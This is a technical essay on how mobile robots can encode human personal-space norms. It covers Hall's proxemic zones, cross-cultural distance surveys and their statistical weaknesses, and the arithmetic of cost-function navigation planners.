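# Personal Space for Robots: Encoding Distance Norms and Their Cultural Variation

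## Personal space and what a robot has to know about it

Personal space is the area around a person in which another's presence causes discomfort. A mobile robot can enter it without touching anyone. A delivery robot that passes 20 cm from the arm of a person standing in a corridor has still behaved badly, because she may flinch, press herself against the wall, or take a dislike to the machine. Engineers who work on this problem call their field social robot navigation. They want robots to behave acceptably around people as well as reach their goal without a collision. They borrow much of their vocabulary from proxemics, the study of how people use the space between them. According to McCall's *Proxemics* (2024), breaching the "bubble" around a person is likely to cause discomfort or anger.

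People learn how close to stand without anyone telling them an exact distance, so the rule is a typical social norm, a shared and usually unwritten expectation about how to behave. A robot can't learn it that way unless someone builds in the ability. Someone has to give it a number, a formula or a set of examples, and the comfortable distance varies between countries, people, places and robots.

### Safe distance and comfortable distance

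The distance a robot needs for safety can mostly be calculated from physics. If the robot travels at 0.5 m per second, takes a tenth of a second to react and brakes at 2 m per second squared, it moves 5 cm before braking and about 6 cm while braking. It therefore stops within roughly 11 cm, well inside the 20 cm of the corridor. An engineer would add a margin for sensor error and for a sudden step by the person, and could justify the total. The calculation does not include how the person feels. The safe distance can also be larger than the comfortable one. At 2 m per second the same robot needs 1.2 m to stop, which may be more room than a relaxed bystander would ask for.

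A robot that moves among people repeats a short cycle, typically several times a second. Cameras or laser scanners detect the people nearby, and software estimates where each one is and how fast each is walking, then predicts where they will be over the next few seconds. The planner, the software that chooses the robot's path or next movement, scores a range of possible movements with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. The wheels carry out the first part of that movement, and the cycle begins again with fresh measurements, since people rarely do exactly what the software predicted.

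Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, give this a formal shape. The robot looks for the path τ that minimises

c(τ) + λ · cˢ(τ, predicted paths of the others)

on the condition that the area its body covers never overlaps a wall or another body. The first term, c, covers ordinary matters such as travel time and smoothness. The second, cˢ, covers social considerations such as personal space, and λ is a weight. Safety is therefore a hard constraint: the planner discards a colliding path however short it is. Comfort is a cost, and a planner can accept a cost if the saving elsewhere is big enough. Say that the close pass in the corridor has a social cost of 5, while a wide detour has none but takes two seconds longer. With λ at 0.3 the close pass adds 1.5 to the total, less than the two seconds, and the robot brushes by. With λ at 0.5 it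 adds 2.5 and the robot goes round. No law of mechanics fixes λ. The definition also leaves open what cˢ looks like, and researchers have filled the gap with various formulas for personal space.

The early museum guide robots avoided collisions but took little account of personal space. RHINO, in Bonn in 1997, and MINERVA, in Washington in 1998, served thousands of tour requests. Their navigation software treated visitors as obstacles that do not react. Mavrogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that this approach avoids collisions in practice. But robots built on it tend to block people's way, and they can fall into what researchers call the "reciprocal dance", in which the robot's move surprises a person, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two briefly dodge back and forth.

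### Hall's four zones

Planners that respect personal space need some idea of how large it is. The usual starting point is *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), in which the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall divided the distances at which people deal with each other into four zones. He gave the limits in feet and inches; the metric figures below are the customary rounded ones.

| Zone | Hall's limits | In metres | What he associated with it |
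|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 18 inches | up to 0.45 | Love-making, wrestling, comforting; a low voice or a whisper |
| Personal | 18 inches to 4 feet | 0.45 to 1.2 | Talk about personal matters, with the other person within or near arm's reach |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet | 1.2 to 3.6 | Impersonal business, working together, casual gatherings |
| Public | beyond 12 feet | beyond 3.6 | Speeches, and the space around important figures |

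A pass at 20 cm falls well inside the intimate zone.

How Hall arrived at these limits matters to anyone who wants to program them. He first talked to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still, and they measured the distance whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, but after further observing people in company, Hall decided that these were too many and settled on four, each with a close and a far phase. He set the boundaries where people's sensory experience of each other changes. The edge of the intimate zone is where one person can feel the warmth of another's body. At about 4 feet, two people can just touch fingers if both stretch out an arm, and beyond that neither can easily get hold of the other. One of Hall's subjects called this boundary the "limit of domination".

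A wheeled robot has no breath and often no arms, so some of the sensations that fix Hall's limits are missing when it approaches. His distances are therefore unlikely to apply unchanged to robots.

Hall based his descriptions on observing and interviewing a narrow group of healthy middle-class adults, mostly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States and many of them in business or the professions. They were in a neutral mood, with no unusual noise or temperature. He called the result "only a first approximation" and said it did not represent human, or even American, behaviour in general. He added that noise or poor light brings people closer together, and that their feelings towards each other at the time are decisive in the distance they keep.

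He also thought that people don't always suffer when a stranger comes within 18 inches. In a crowded lift or underground train, they keep still, hold their hands at their sides and stare into the distance, which makes being so close no longer intimate. A planner with a single radius would treat closeness in a packed lift and in an empty corridor alike, even though the two situations are different.

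In *A personalized robot companion*, Syrdal, Koay and colleagues (2007) object that Hall was mainly interested in differences between cultures and offers no theory of what governs distance between a person and a robot. They also report that researchers had trouble replicating his measurements, both in experiments and in the field. Their own summary of Hall puts the outer limit of personal distance at 1.5 m, about 28 cm beyond his 4 feet. Two engineers could therefore both cite Hall, yet the one using the summary would program a robot to keep further away than the one using his book.

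### Contact and non-contact cultures

Hall took the words "contact" and "non-contact" from the Swiss zoologist Heini Hediger, who had used them to classify animal species. People in a contact culture stand close and touch often, unlike people in a non-contact culture. In *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior* (1963), Hall described the non-contact group as the part of the American population, mainly of North European origin, that has many prohibitions against touching strangers and casual acquaintances. He contrasted this group with the Arabs he had interviewed. When the Arabs came close, Americans backed away until they were out of range of smell. The Arabs complained that Americans spoke too quietly, directed their breath away and made too little eye contact, while the Americans found the Arabs' gaze and warm breath disturbing. Being close enough to smell someone meant intimacy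 to an American, but Hall thought it simply made an Arab feel at home in an encounter.

Hall held that, besides standing at different distances, cultures may divide space by different relationships, such as family and non-family in Spain and Portugal, and that they rely on different senses to do it. His best-known German example can't be explained by a radius around a person. As a student in Colorado, he stood talking on a doorstep while a Prussian artist chatted with friends inside, 50 or 60 feet away. The artist crossed the room and shouted at him for entering without a greeting. Hall later interpreted this to mean that he had intruded as soon as he could see in. If that is right, a robot could keep several metres away from someone and still intrude by stopping in the doorway.

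But one artist's anger is not enough to establish a German norm, and much of *The Hidden Dimension* rests on episodes like this. Hall was fairly open about it. He described his Arab material as tentative because it came from such a small part of the culture, and in *Proxemics* (1968) he admitted that, with a few exceptions, he had never been really certain of his interpretations of behaviour in other cultures. Commenting on that article in the same issue, the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell complained that he had hoped for an orderly account of Hall's postulates and methods and had received notes instead.

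Watson and Graves (1966), in *Quantitative Research in Proxemic Behavior*, observed 32 Arab and American college students under controlled conditions and found that the Arabs interacted with each other at closer range and more directly than the Americans did, as Hall had predicted. This is decent evidence of a difference between those two groups of students, but thin evidence for sorting the world's societies into two kinds. McCall still lists whether systematic cultural differences exist, and why, among the field's open questions. Researchers have since produced national figures for preferred distance in dozens of countries.

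### Four ways to measure a preference

Asking people directly what distance they prefer yields little. Hall once asked a class how near a third person could come to two people in conversation before intruding. The Americans had no answer, although each was sure they could tell when it happened. A German, and an Italian who had worked in Germany, both said seven feet without hesitation. Researchers therefore use less direct methods, four of which recur in work on robots.

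The first is stop distance, the distance at which a person stops approaching, or asks the approacher to stop, because coming closer would be uncomfortable. Syrdal and colleagues measured it with 33 staff and students in the living room of the University of Hertfordshire's "Robot House". A hidden operator drove a robot across the room, and the participant pressed a button on a handheld device when it should come no closer. The button stopped the robot in half of the conditions and only recorded the moment in the others. Even with one method, one room and participants from one university, the distances varied. Participants let the robot come closer from the side than from straight ahead, and closer when it was bringing them something to handle than when it only took spoken commands or had no task. They also let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanoid ones. Twelve of the participants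 returned over several weeks, and by the fifth week they accepted a smaller distance than at the start.

Other researchers ask participants to place figures, such as dolls or silhouettes, or to position a real robot where it seems right. Hall reports work by the psychologist Kenneth Little in which people judged the spacing of two live people, two dolls and two wooden cylinders in nearly the same way. He cautions that these participants are judging from outside the encounter. Positioning a robot relative to one's own body avoids this problem but requires a robot. A cheaper method is to show participants drawings or photographs of people at various distances and ask them to rate each one or mark the one that seems comfortable, without anyone approaching them.

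Cameras or laser scanners record where people actually walk, and researchers use these tracked trajectories to compute the clearance, the smallest gap between robot and person. Hall used a forerunner of this method, a series of photographs taken over two years of people waiting on a streetcar platform. Tracking captures behaviour that people could not describe, but that behaviour depends partly on how much room the walls and the crowd left them.

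These methods measure different quantities, so their results differ even when every measurement is accurate. For example, the same woman might stop an approaching robot at 60 cm, place it at 1 m for a conversation, and walk past it at 40 cm in a narrow corridor. The 60 cm is the closest she lets a robot approach, the 1 m is the distance she likes, and the 40 cm is a compromise that lasts about a second. An engineer who averaged the three would get 67 cm, which doesn't describe any of these situations.

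Comfortable distance also depends on who approaches. In earlier trials by the Hertfordshire group, many participants were comfortable walking up to a stationary robot, a large minority of them to within Hall's intimate zone, but the results were less clear when the robot approached them. Position in the room matters too. Tennis and Dabbs (1976), in *Race, setting, and actor-target differences in personal space*, tested pairs of women students with direct and indirect measures, with each woman both approaching and being approached. The direct measures gave larger distances in a corner than in the centre of the room, perhaps because a corner leaves nowhere to retreat to. A corridor wall has a somewhat similar effect.

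### Between centres or between edges

Even studies that use the same method can report different distances because they measure between different points. Some measure from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person, which is convenient for tracking software that represents each body as a point. Others measure the gap between the nearest edges, which is what the person experiences.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot is round with a radius of 25 cm, and the person's shoulders are 50 cm across, with one shoulder pointing towards the robot's path. A gap of 20 cm between their edges is then 70 cm between their centres (20 + 25 + 25). In Hall's table, the edge distance is well within the intimate zone, and the centre distance is well within the personal zone. If a robot with a radius of 40 cm also keeps 70 cm between centres, the gap shrinks to 5 cm, but the logged distance is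 still 70 cm.

Bodies are also wider than they are deep. A person who measures 50 cm across the shoulders may be only 26 cm from chest to back. When the smaller robot's centre is 1 m from the person's, the gap is 50 cm at the shoulder and 62 cm at the chest. If a study measured between centres, part of any difference it found between side and frontal approaches can come from body shape.

The choice between measuring from centres and measuring from edges can reverse a comparison. Suppose a tracking study in one country reports an average of 90 cm between centres, using a robot with a 20 cm radius, and a stop-distance study in another country reports 60 cm between edges. The first population seems to want 30 cm more room. But subtracting the robot's radius and 25 cm for half a person's shoulder width leaves the first population with a gap of 45 cm, which is 15 cm less than the second's.

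## A survey of preferred distances in 42 countries

Asking everyone the same question in the same form is the surest way to keep differences of method out of a comparison between countries. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) did this in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, surveying 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries in 2013. They studied distances between people, not from robots, but an engineer who wants a starting value for Argentina or Saudi Arabia could easily end up using their figures.

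### The drawing

Each participant received a sheet showing two human-like figures, A on the left and B on the right, and a scale from 0 to 220 cm. In this paper version of the stop-distance task, participants imagined being A and marked where B should stop for A to still feel comfortable in a conversation. They did this three times, for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person, which the researchers matched to Hall's social, personal and intimate distances. Because the scale ran from one figure to the other, a mark is probably closer to an edge-to-edge gap than to a centre-to-centre distance. The task used very few words, which left little room for translation errors.

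Local co-authors recruited people in person, through advertisements and acquaintances and in shopping malls, and tried to find ordinary residents rather than students. Participants were 17 to 88 years old, with an average age of 39. National samples ranged from 56 people in Romania to 614 in Croatia. The survey had 53 sites in 42 countries, so at least 31 countries had only one site, and most of the "national" averages describe people from a single place.

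### The national averages

The article shows the averages in a chart. In *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*, Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020) measured the chart with image software and published the readings for 40 of the countries, leaving out Hong Kong and Uganda. The table gives ten of these readings, rounded to the nearest centimetre.

| Country | People | Stranger (cm) | Acquaintance (cm) | Close person (cm) |
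|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 56 | 135 | 92 | 48 |
| Hungary | 237 | 129 | 107 | 83 |
| Saudi Arabia | 198 | 125 | 104 | 96 |
| Turkey | 391 | 123 | 93 | 59 |
| China | 119 | 115 | 83 | 58 |
| Norway | 100 | 104 | 72 | 37 |
| Germany | 154 | 96 | 70 | 43 |
| United States | 424 | 95 | 69 | 49 |
| Peru | 102 | 81 | 64 | 45 |
| Argentina | 201 | 77 | 59 | 41 |

These readings are approximate and could be off by several centimetres. The reading for Croatia is within 2 mm of the pre-pandemic average for strangers given in *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* (Hromatko, Grus and Kolđeraj, 2021). But the reading for Estonia is 93 cm for acquaintances, while *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic* (Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues, 2021), which used the original data, reports that Estonians wanted at least 100 cm.

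A more serious problem is in the 2017 article's own "overall" averages, which are 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close people. The first can't be an average, because it is higher than the reading for Romania, the country with the largest distance. All three figures match the intercepts of the article's statistical models, which are the values the models give when every other variable is zero. Here that seems to mean a country with no human development and an average temperature of zero. The mean of the 40 national readings is 103 cm for strangers, 79 cm for acquaintances and 56 cm for close people. An engineer who used 135 cm as the average for strangers would overstate it by about 30 cm.

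Romania's first place is also uncertain. Its sample had 56 people, only 8 of them men. If Romanians vary as much as Croatians do, Romania's average has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 cm either way, and Hungary's average lies within that range.

The distance people in a country prefer to keep from strangers is a poor guide to the distance they prefer from close people. Norwegians preferred a roughly average distance from strangers but the smallest from close people. Saudis wanted as much room from a close person as Germans did from a stranger. Sorokowska and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 between the distances for strangers and acquaintances, but only 0.38 between those for strangers and close people.

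### Age, gender and temperature

Sorokowska and colleagues tested eight possible influences on each of the three distances. Only age, gender and temperature had statistically significant effects, and none of them affected all three distances.

Preferred distance from acquaintances and from close people increased by 0.08 cm with each year of age, so a 70-year-old would want about 4 cm more than a 20-year-old. Age made no reliable difference with strangers. Women wanted 3.7 cm more than men from strangers and 2.7 cm more from acquaintances, but there was practically no difference for close people. Most earlier studies had found that women prefer to be closer. The drawing did not specify the sex of person B, and the researchers suspect that this affected the answers. However, *Perceived Interpersonal Distances*, a comparison of young Taiwanese and young Southeast Asians, reports that men also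 generally kept shorter distances in research done during the pandemic.

Temperature had larger effects, which were opposite for strangers and close people. For each degree (presumably Celsius) of higher average yearly temperature, people preferred to be 0.82 cm closer to strangers and 1.27 cm farther from close people. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that physical warmth makes people feel socially closer, that people in cold places compensate for the cold by staying near those they are close to, and that infections in hot places discourage close contact. There is little support in the data for the last idea, since neither of their two measures of parasites predicted any of the distances. National wealth and development, population growth and favouritism towards one's own group had no significant effect either.

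These findings are exploratory, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing eight influences on three distances takes 24 tests, and at the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one positive result. Only the effect of temperature on distance from close people would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Even that effect could depend heavily on a few extreme countries, such as cold Norway at 37 cm and hot Saudi Arabia at 96 cm.

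### Variation within one country

Knowing someone's country probably helps only modestly in predicting the distance they prefer. The article does not report how the variation divides between countries and individuals, so this is a rough estimate. The 40 national averages for strangers have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 13 cm. Hromatko and colleagues report a standard deviation of 28.74 cm among individual Croatians before the pandemic, around an average of 108.86 cm. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of Croatians wanted between 80 and 138 cm. That range includes nearly all the national averages, from Peru's to Romania's.

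Squaring these figures gives variances, which can be added. The variance between countries is about 180 and the variance within Croatia about 826, so if Croatia is typical, some 18% of the variation lies between countries and 82% between people in the same country. There was no second country to check this assumption against, and the true share could be a good deal higher or lower. But differences between countries would account for half of the total only if the standard deviation within the other countries were less than half of Croatia's.

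Knowing which country a stranger is from improves a guess at how much room they want by roughly 3 cm. The typical error would be about 32 cm using the 40-country average of 103 cm for everybody, and about 29 cm using the average for the stranger's own country.

The gain is bigger for extreme pairs of countries. If preferences within each country varied as much as they do in Croatia, a randomly chosen Romanian would want more room than a randomly chosen Argentinian about nine times out of ten. A Chinese person would want more room than an American only about two times out of three, with national averages that differ by 19 cm. For a German and an American, the odds are nearly even.

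Anyone who still wants one number per country also has to choose which number. The average is probably a bad choice. Participants marked the point where the other person should stop, so someone who stops at the national average has come too close for about half the population. A stranger would have to stop at about 146 cm to satisfy nine out of ten Croatians, which is further away than the average in any of the 40 countries. A survey can't settle whether to satisfy half the population or nine tenths, because that is a judgement about whose discomfort to accept.

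Some of the individual variation has identifiable causes. *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances* (Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across many countries, people who were maltreated as children tend to prefer more distance from both friends and strangers. Knowing a person's nationality does not reveal this history, and a stranger should not ask about it.

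The 18% estimate may also explain why readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same chart. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* reported that answers "varied widely between countries", while the study *Seat Choice in a Crowded Café* cites the survey as evidence of "fairly strong agreement among countries" about distance from strangers. Both descriptions are defensible, because the gap between Argentina and Romania is far too large to be chance, but most countries lie within 15 cm of the average.

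### Hall's two kinds of culture

Sorokowska and colleagues summarise Hall's division by region. Southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries count as contact cultures, and North America, Northern Europe and Asia as non-contact cultures. If the division is right, people in contact cultures should want less distance.

On average, people in contact cultures prefer slightly shorter distances from strangers than people in non-contact cultures. The mean is about 99 cm across the ten contact countries in the readings: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Saudi Arabia. It is about 107 cm across the twelve non-contact countries, if Britain, Germany, Norway and Estonia stand for Northern Europe alongside the United States, Canada, China, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. This 8 cm difference is small compared with the differences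 within the contact group, where the mean is 77 cm in Argentina and 116 cm in Colombia. With close people, both groups average about 56 cm.

Saudi Arabia, the only Arab country in the group, fits Hall's account worst. Its people wanted more room than almost anyone else in all three relationships, the opposite of what Hall reported about Arabs and of what Watson and Graves found among students. One possible reason is that more than half of the Saudi participants were women, and the difference between the sexes was especially large there. A woman who pictured B as a male stranger may well have placed him far away. Hall's Arab informants may also have differed from the 198 Saudi participants.

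Geography is also a poor predictor in Eastern Europe, which the regional summary doesn't cover. Romania and Bulgaria share a border, but the average distance for strangers is 135 cm in Romania and 83 cm in Bulgaria. At least part of that 52 cm difference is more likely to come from who was sampled, 56 people from one place and 102 from another, than from different national norms.

Hall's division was also about touch, which the drawing does not measure. For *Affective interpersonal touch*, researchers asked more than 14,000 people in 45 countries whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged a partner, a friend or their youngest child in the past week. People in warmer countries reported more kinds of touch. That fits Hall's map better, but it is hard to square with the 2017 survey, in which people in warmer countries wanted more distance from those close to them. Either touching and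 standing close are largely separate habits, or one of the two questionnaires does not measure what it seems to. In both cases, a single label such as "contact culture" leaves out more than it offers a robot's designer.

### Marks on paper

Sorokowska and colleagues point out that they recorded preferences, not real choices. The wording may also have steered people, since a "close" person suggests a close distance. And because participants answered all three questions together, some may have simply spaced their marks apart without considering each one carefully. Researchers still rely on such methods. *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, a newer comparison of Spain, Italy and Japan, uses a two-dimensional on-screen task.

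The task used to measure preferred distance can affect the result more than the country does. *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic* reports that participants placed a stranger at 4.64 m on average and someone they lived with at 1.72 m. The first figure is more than twice the longest distance on the 2017 sheet. Fear of infection must account for some of this, but it can hardly explain why people wanted 1.72 m from members of their own household.

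Gokmen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the marks reflect behaviour. They compared the national distances with the early spread of COVID-19, up to 7 April 2020, and found that cases grew more slowly where people preferred to stand further apart. Distance from strangers accounted for 19% of the variation in growth rates, though Turkey, which has one of the largest preferred distances, had the fastest growth of the 40 countries. Each model had one distance measure as its only predictor, so differences in testing, travel or government responses could have produced the same pattern.

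### Changes since 2020

The pandemic then changed these distances. In *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024), Croy, Heller and colleagues analysed nearly 14,000 cases from two international surveys, one from two years before the pandemic and the other from May and June 2021, when infections were relatively low. Preferred distances were 54% larger in the second survey. They had grown in every country and every type of relationship, and most among people who considered themselves vulnerable to disease. A 54% rise in the 40-country average for strangers would add 56 cm, about as much as the gap between Argentina and Romania in 2013.

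The same participants reported touching each other more often than people had before the pandemic, which Croy and colleagues had not expected. This finding is a good reason to doubt that someone who asks for 50% more distance will actually keep it.

Studies in single countries mostly found the same increase. Hromatko and colleagues questioned 805 Croatians online in April and May 2020 and found larger preferred distances than in earlier Croatian samples, although these were different people and four fifths of the new group were women. Preferred distance from strangers also differed between islanders and mainlanders, so there is regional variation even in a country of about four million people. In the United States, Holt, Zapetis and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space increases during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found larger personal space towards both real and virtual people. Givon-Benjio,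 Sokolover and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, found that after the outbreak people perceived others as further away than they really were. A change in the distance people ask for may therefore partly be a change in how they judge distance.

It is much less clear whether the increase has lasted. In spring 2020, Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021), in *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, interviewed 136 Germans who expected to keep somewhat more distance even after all risk of infection had gone. But in follow-ups that August and October, their preferred distance rose and fell with the number of infections in Germany. *Social distancing between personal belongings during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites several studies in which distances grew only among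 people who felt at risk, whatever the actual danger. If feeling at risk is the main cause, much of the increase has probably faded along with the fear. The second survey by Croy and colleagues ended in June 2021, too early to settle the question, so a designer who takes a national figure from the 2013 data can't be sure it still holds.

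## Writing personal space into a planner

After choosing a distance, a designer still has to decide what the robot should do when it can't keep that distance. A strict ban on coming within 1 m of anyone would leave the robot stuck behind a person standing in the middle of a corridor 1.5 m wide. Most planners that respect personal space therefore penalize closeness instead of imposing a hard constraint.

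### Kirby's planner

Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi built a planner of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *COMPANION* (2009). Rachel Kirby developed it further in her thesis, *Social Robot Navigation* (2010). The planner has separate cost functions for the distance travelled, for personal space and for keeping to one side of a hallway, and it looks for the route with the lowest weighted total. It considers all of these while planning the whole route, so the robot can move over long before it meets anyone. An engineer can add a convention by writing another cost function, and Kirby also changed the robot's behaviour by swapping in cost functions for different sociocultural conventions.

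Barnaud, Morgado and colleagues (2014), in *Proxemics models for human-aware navigation in robotics*, describe the shape of Kirby's personal space as two halves of different bell curves, joined at the plane that separates a person's front from their back. If the robot is x metres ahead of or behind the person and y metres to the side, the cost is

exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σₛ²)

where σₛ is the width at the sides, and σₓ is the front width if the robot is ahead of the person and the rear width if it is behind. The cost is 1 at the person's own position and falls smoothly towards 0. This is an asymmetric Gaussian, after the mathematical name for the bell curve.

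Planners with this shape often tie the widths to the person's walking speed v. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2021) sets the front value to 2v or 0.5, whichever is larger, the side value to two thirds of the front value and the rear value to half of it. For someone walking at 1 m per second, this gives 2 in front, 1.33 at the sides and 1 behind, the same values that *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020) uses as an example. If these are widths in metres, the penalty for a robot 2 m from the walker is 0.61 in front, 0.32 at the side and 0.14 behind.

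But both papers call these numbers variances, which are the squares of widths, and the formula in *Group-based Motion Prediction* uses them as variances. A variance of 2 means a width of 1.41 m. An engineer who used 2 as the width in the formula above would lengthen the space in front of the walker by about 40%. The same mistake with the value of 0.5 for a standing person would shorten the space in front of them by about 30%.

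Kirby tested the planner in simulation and then had a robot called Grace pass people in a hallway. Participants interpreted Grace's behavior according to human social norms and ascribed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved. This is good evidence that people notice whether a robot follows such conventions, though it only weakly supports any particular width or weight.

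### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to travel 6 m and a person is standing exactly halfway. The robot goes round in two straight segments and passes at a distance d, measured between centres. It pays 1 for each metre of path, plus a charge for discomfort, which in this simplified version it pays only once, at the closest point:

total = 2√(9 + d²) + w · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here σ is the width of the personal space, the same in every direction, and w is the price of discomfort. With w at 1, the worst possible discomfort is worth a detour of one metre. The total is lowest where a slightly wider detour would add as much path as it saves in discomfort, which happens when

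exp(−d²/2σ²) = 2σ² / (w√(9 + d²))

The table gives the solutions for five settings.

| Width σ (m) | Price w | Best distance d (m) | Extra path (m) | Discomfort still paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 1.13 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 1.20 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Widening the personal space by a third moves the robot 12 cm farther from the person. Tripling the penalty for entering that space moves the robot 22 cm farther away, even though the space stays the same size. An engineer who reports only the width therefore hasn't fully specified the norm.

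The last two rows follow from the formula, although they look wrong. With w at 1, the best distance peaks at about 1.08 m when σ is near 0.77 m and then shrinks. Once σ exceeds 1.22 m, the optimal path goes straight through the person. A very wide bell curve is nearly flat around its centre, so a small step aside barely reduces the discomfort, and getting clear of it would lengthen the path by more than one metre, the most that removing all the discomfort can justify. The hard constraint on collisions would still prevent an impact, but the robot would pass as close to the person as the constraint allowed.

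Something similar happened in tests with *HuNavSim* (2023), a simulator of pedestrians for testing robots. One of the planners added a penalty around each person. When most of the available trajectories were heavily penalized, the robot simply headed for its goal. It intruded more on people's intimate space and stayed closer to the nearest person, on average, than in a scenario where it passed people.

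Penalizing discomfort along the whole path creates another difficulty. Grid planners usually add up the penalties of every cell the path crosses. Suppose a robot can either drive straight on or make a rectangular detour around a person standing on an open floor. If the basic penalty per metre is more than about 0.57 times the discomfort penalty at the peak of the bell, driving straight on has the lowest total penalty. Just below that ratio, the best path jumps to about 1.6 widths from the person, or 71 cm for a σ of 0.45 m. An engineer who changes only the basic penalty can therefore make the robot pass at 71 cm or more, but never at 50 cm.

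The same arithmetic applies to national differences. In the 42-country survey, the average distance for strangers was about 77 cm in Argentina and 135 cm in Romania. These are conversation distances between people, so applying them to a passing robot is only an illustration. In the simplified example, with σ fixed at 0.45 m, moving the robot from the Argentine distance to the Romanian one would require raising w from 0.57 to about 11, almost a twentyfold increase in the weight on discomfort. Changing the width σ alone would not be enough, because with w at 1 the best distance never exceeds 1.08 m.

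An engineer also can't infer both the width and the penalty weight from one observed distance. A width of 0.45 m with a weight of about 1.8 produces a pass at 1.03 m, and so does a width of 0.60 m with a weight of 1. But the two planners behave differently in other situations. If a corridor allows only a pass at 0.50 m, the first planner will take another route up to 0.96 m longer to avoid it, while the second will accept at most 0.71 m of extra distance.

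Other norms enter the total in the same way. Suppose the robot should pass on the right, and the planner adds a penalty k for passing on the left, but a wall forces any pass on the right to within 40 cm of the person. With σ at 0.45 m and w at 1, the total is 6.73 for passing on the right and 6.40 plus k for passing on the left at the best distance. The robot breaks the keep-right rule if k is below 0.33 and intrudes on the person if k is above it. The values of k and w therefore determine which norm the robot breaks, though the designer may never have considered which violation is ruder.

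*SoGuDiff* (2026) describes weighted terms for norms as long-established practice and says that designers either set the weights by hand or learn them from human demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers weights that would explain the observed behaviour. Demonstrations give the weights some basis in what people do. But if they all come from similar corridors, the width of the personal space and the weight on entering it may be as hard to separate as they are with the single distance above. A newer method scores each candidate movement against a vision-language model's response to a hand-written prompt. The designer can then change the convention by rewording the prompt, but can no longer read off the weight on discomfort as a number.

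### The shape of personal space

*Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) gives a practical reason for a larger front around a walking person, which is that it keeps the robot from crossing ahead of her and lowers the risk of a collision. The front value of 2v has a similar effect, because the bell extends further over the floor ahead of her as she walks faster. Much of the long front therefore accounts for where she is about to be, and would be useful even if she didn't mind robots coming close. A planner that also predicts her path may count the same movement twice.

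This reason no longer applies when she stands still. The 2016 paper switches to a round shape for a standing person because the asymmetric one would let the robot pass too close behind her. *Socially Aware Motion Planning for Service Robots Using LiDAR and RGB-D Camera* (2024) also uses a circle for standing people and an egg shape for walking people. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones* uses a round space too when the robot doesn't know which way a person is facing, as with someone behind a bathroom door.

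The difference is large enough to change the robot's route. If the person in the worked example stands sideways to the robot's line of travel, the robot can pass in front of them or behind. For someone standing still, the speed-based rule gives variances of 0.5 in front and 0.25 behind, or widths of about 71 cm and 50 cm. With w at 1, the best passing distance is then 1.08 m in front and 96 cm behind. The total that the planner minimizes is 6.46 for passing behind and 6.69 for passing in front, so the robot always goes behind. For the small round robot described earlier, with a radius of 25 cm, that leaves about 58 cm between its edge and the person's back.

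People may well dislike a planner that treats personal space as shorter behind a person than in front. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, found that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than when it passed in front. The obvious explanation is that people can't watch a robot behind them. If the finding holds generally, such a planner systematically chooses the less comfortable side.

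In the Hertfordshire experiments, by contrast, people let a robot come closer from the side than from straight ahead, which supports a personal space that extends farther in front than to the sides. But that robot was driving towards the participant, which poses a different threat from a robot going past. In measurements between two standing people, the space has also been nearly circular. Each result could be right for its own situation, in which case no single shape will suit every encounter.

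Barnaud and colleagues tested the shape against an experiment that Efran and Cheyne published in 1973. Two people stood 0.61 to 1.37 m apart in a narrow corridor, pretending to talk, and 1,256 passers-by had to walk either between them or behind one of them. The wider the gap, the more people walked through it. Barnaud and colleagues put a simulated robot in the same corridors with 8,091 combinations of models and settings and looked for those that matched the passers-by's choices. The personal spaces that matched well were generally long in front and short behind, which they concluded was incompatible with Hall's concentric circles.

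Their best overall fit has variances of 0.9 in front, 0.1 behind and 1.5 at the sides, so this personal space is, oddly, widest at the sides. The two people faced each other along the line that the passers-by had to cross, so the data contain almost nothing about the space beside them. The large side value mainly reflects the room that the model reserves around the walker. Two of the three values also lie at the edge of the range that the researchers searched. The data are decent evidence that people avoid stepping in front of someone in conversation, but they can't establish the full shape of the personal space.

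Some planners add a separate cost for interrupting people who are talking, so the robot must detect conversations. Barnaud and colleagues found that personal space alone matched the passers-by with an error of 0.084, and that adding an interaction cost barely changed this. Models with only the interaction cost had errors of 0.23 or more. Extending the personal space slightly further in front of each person had the same effect as adding the interaction cost. A robot may therefore not need to detect a conversation between two people standing close together, though the researchers left open whether this holds for larger groups or greater distances.

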